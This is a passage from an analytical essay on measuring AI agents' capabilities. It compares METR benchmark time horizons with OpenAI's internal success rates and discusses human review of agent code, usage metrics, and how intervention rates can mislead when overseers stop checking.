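But impossible tasks explain much less of the gap at 50%, where METR's 40 hours is 18 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 92% of tasks that take 2 hours 13 minutes. To lower that to 50%, nearly half of all delegated tasks would have to be impossible, which is hard to believe because experienced researchers chose what to delegate.

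The different definitions of success can explain more. If agents and people together complete over 70% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate isn't far below the 84% that METR's curve predicts for 5.7-hour tasks. METR's agents get no help, so counting every assisted success would be too generous. But METR's instructions contain everything the agent needs, so a researcher who mentions a missing file path is only supplying what a METR task would have included from the start, whereas one who corrects a wrong conclusion is doing part of the agent's work.

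The size of the gap depends on what the interventions were for. If most of them supplied missing information, the benchmark horizon is a fair measure of skill on well-described work, and the internal horizon mostly reflects how poorly people describe their work. If most corrected mistakes, Naam is right that the benchmarks overstate what agents can do. OpenAI could find out by having people sort a few hundred interventions into these two groups.

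Either way, based on Naam's figures, a manager who reads "40 hours" on METR's chart shouldn't expect an AI to complete a week's work unsupervised. METR has never claimed that it could, but people often read its chart that way.

### Work that only people can grade

METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an account of them in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs, and its employees considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

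The result on evaluation design is second-hand, and how much it shows depends on details such as the number of designs. If each of a model's designs had a 20% chance of being useful, the chance that none would be useful is about one in nine for ten designs, but only about one in 800 for thirty. A blind comparison with human researchers' designs would also help, since METR's staff might reject most of those too.

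Anthropic has published more of these details for a test of a related skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in, which left 92 pairs of proposals with one preferred in each. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences, while Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%.

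Guessing would score 50%, so the model's score was a little over a third of the way from chance to human agreement. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval for its score runs from about 50% to 70%. This is good evidence that the model did worse than people, but weak evidence that it did better than guessing.

The 77% also shows the limits of such tests. Even after discussion and filtering, experts disagree about nearly a quarter of the pairs, so there is no answer key against which a model could score 100%. The filtering also removed the cases where researchers were unsure, which may be where good judgement is most valuable.

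Human review is just as important for work that has passed an automatic check, because code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, duplicate something the project already has, or ignore its conventions. An evaluator can measure this by asking the project's maintainers whether they would accept the passing code. The maintainers should see code by people and by agents, unlabelled and mixed together, because they reject some human work too. If they accept 50% of the agents' passing code and 80% of the human code, the agents' rate should be compared with 80% rather than 100%.

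The evaluator should also record how long it takes to make the code acceptable. Suppose reviewers look at 100 passing changes, each of which would have taken a programmer 90 minutes. They accept 50 as they are, fix 30 in 20 minutes each, and throw away 20, which a programmer then has to write from scratch. If each review takes 10 minutes, the total is

100 × 10 + 30 × 20 + 20 × 90 = 3,400 minutes

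Without the agent, the same changes would have taken 9,000 minutes. The agent scores 100% on the tests and 50% in the reviews, and it saves 62% of the programmers' time, before counting any time spent on changes that failed the tests. None of these figures can be calculated from the others.

Review can also find faults after publication. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results by an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. As agents produce more work, people may have to spend much more time checking it.

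### What usage figures add, and what they hide

Companies can collect some measures from agents' everyday work without running tests. They cover far more tasks than any benchmark, and the tasks are ones people want done. But most of these measures also reflect factors other than the agent's ability.

*Spending* and *running time* are the easiest measures to collect. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautions that higher spending can reflect more activity, but also more expensive models or changes in the models' behaviour and scaffolds. An agent that works for six hours without making progress adds more running time than one that solves the problem in ten minutes.

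*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* asked engineers what value their week's tasks had created, and 59% named experiments and learning that had "not yet brought tangible value". Some of that work may prove valuable later. In the same study, 18% described the time spent verifying the agent's output, which sometimes exceeded the time saved.

*Estimates of time saved* come closer to what an employer wants to know, but they depend on the survey's questions. The hours question in that study covered only the respondent's own tool and left out the time people spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material. For example, an engineer can save two hours by sending out a long AI-written document that takes four colleagues an hour each to get through. The question also left out the mental effort of working with agents, which 31% of technical users reported had increased and 51% reported had decreased.

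OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. The answers show that respondents value the agents highly, but the trade was hypothetical.

What people do can be better evidence about agents than what they say. OpenAI's September report describes a fall in posts to one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Attendance also fell at several teams' drop-in sessions for such questions, and one team stopped holding them. Nobody was asking fewer questions to make the agents look good. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead, though researchers may also have been asking fewer questions for reasons unrelated to agents.

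*Output measures* have the opposite weakness because they include everything that affects the result. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside attempt to separate such causes. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined benchmarks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment included no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check that judgement.

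Even measures with similar names may not be comparable. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate covers all of the work, weighted by the time it would take people. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers had already chosen to delegate, so the two figures cannot be used to rank the companies' agents.

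The *intervention rate*, the share of tasks in which a person steps in, seems closest to a measure of how well an agent works alone. It also depends on how closely people are watching. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 20% of tasks, and the staff only step in when they notice one:

| | First month | Sixth month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with a serious mistake | 20% | 20% |
| Share of mistakes that staff notice | 75% | 25% |
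| Intervention rate | 15% | 5% |
| Tasks with an unnoticed mistake | 5% | 15% |

The agent hasn't changed, but the intervention rate has fallen by two thirds because the staff have come to trust it. Three times as many mistakes now reach customers.

A simple count also treats all interventions alike. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of people doing data analysis with agents, uses a finer method. Two researchers watched screen recordings, read the prompts and listened to participants thinking aloud, then placed each session on a five-level scale of how much of the decision the person had kept. This takes much longer than counting, but it can distinguish a person who approves each step from one who has handed over the whole problem.

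A random audit would solve the worst of these problems for the airline. Each week, someone who doesn't know whether staff intervened could fully check 100 randomly chosen requests, including ones nobody complained about. If staff intervene less often and the audit finds no more mistakes than before, the agent probably needs less help. If the audit finds more, the staff have stopped looking for mistakes.
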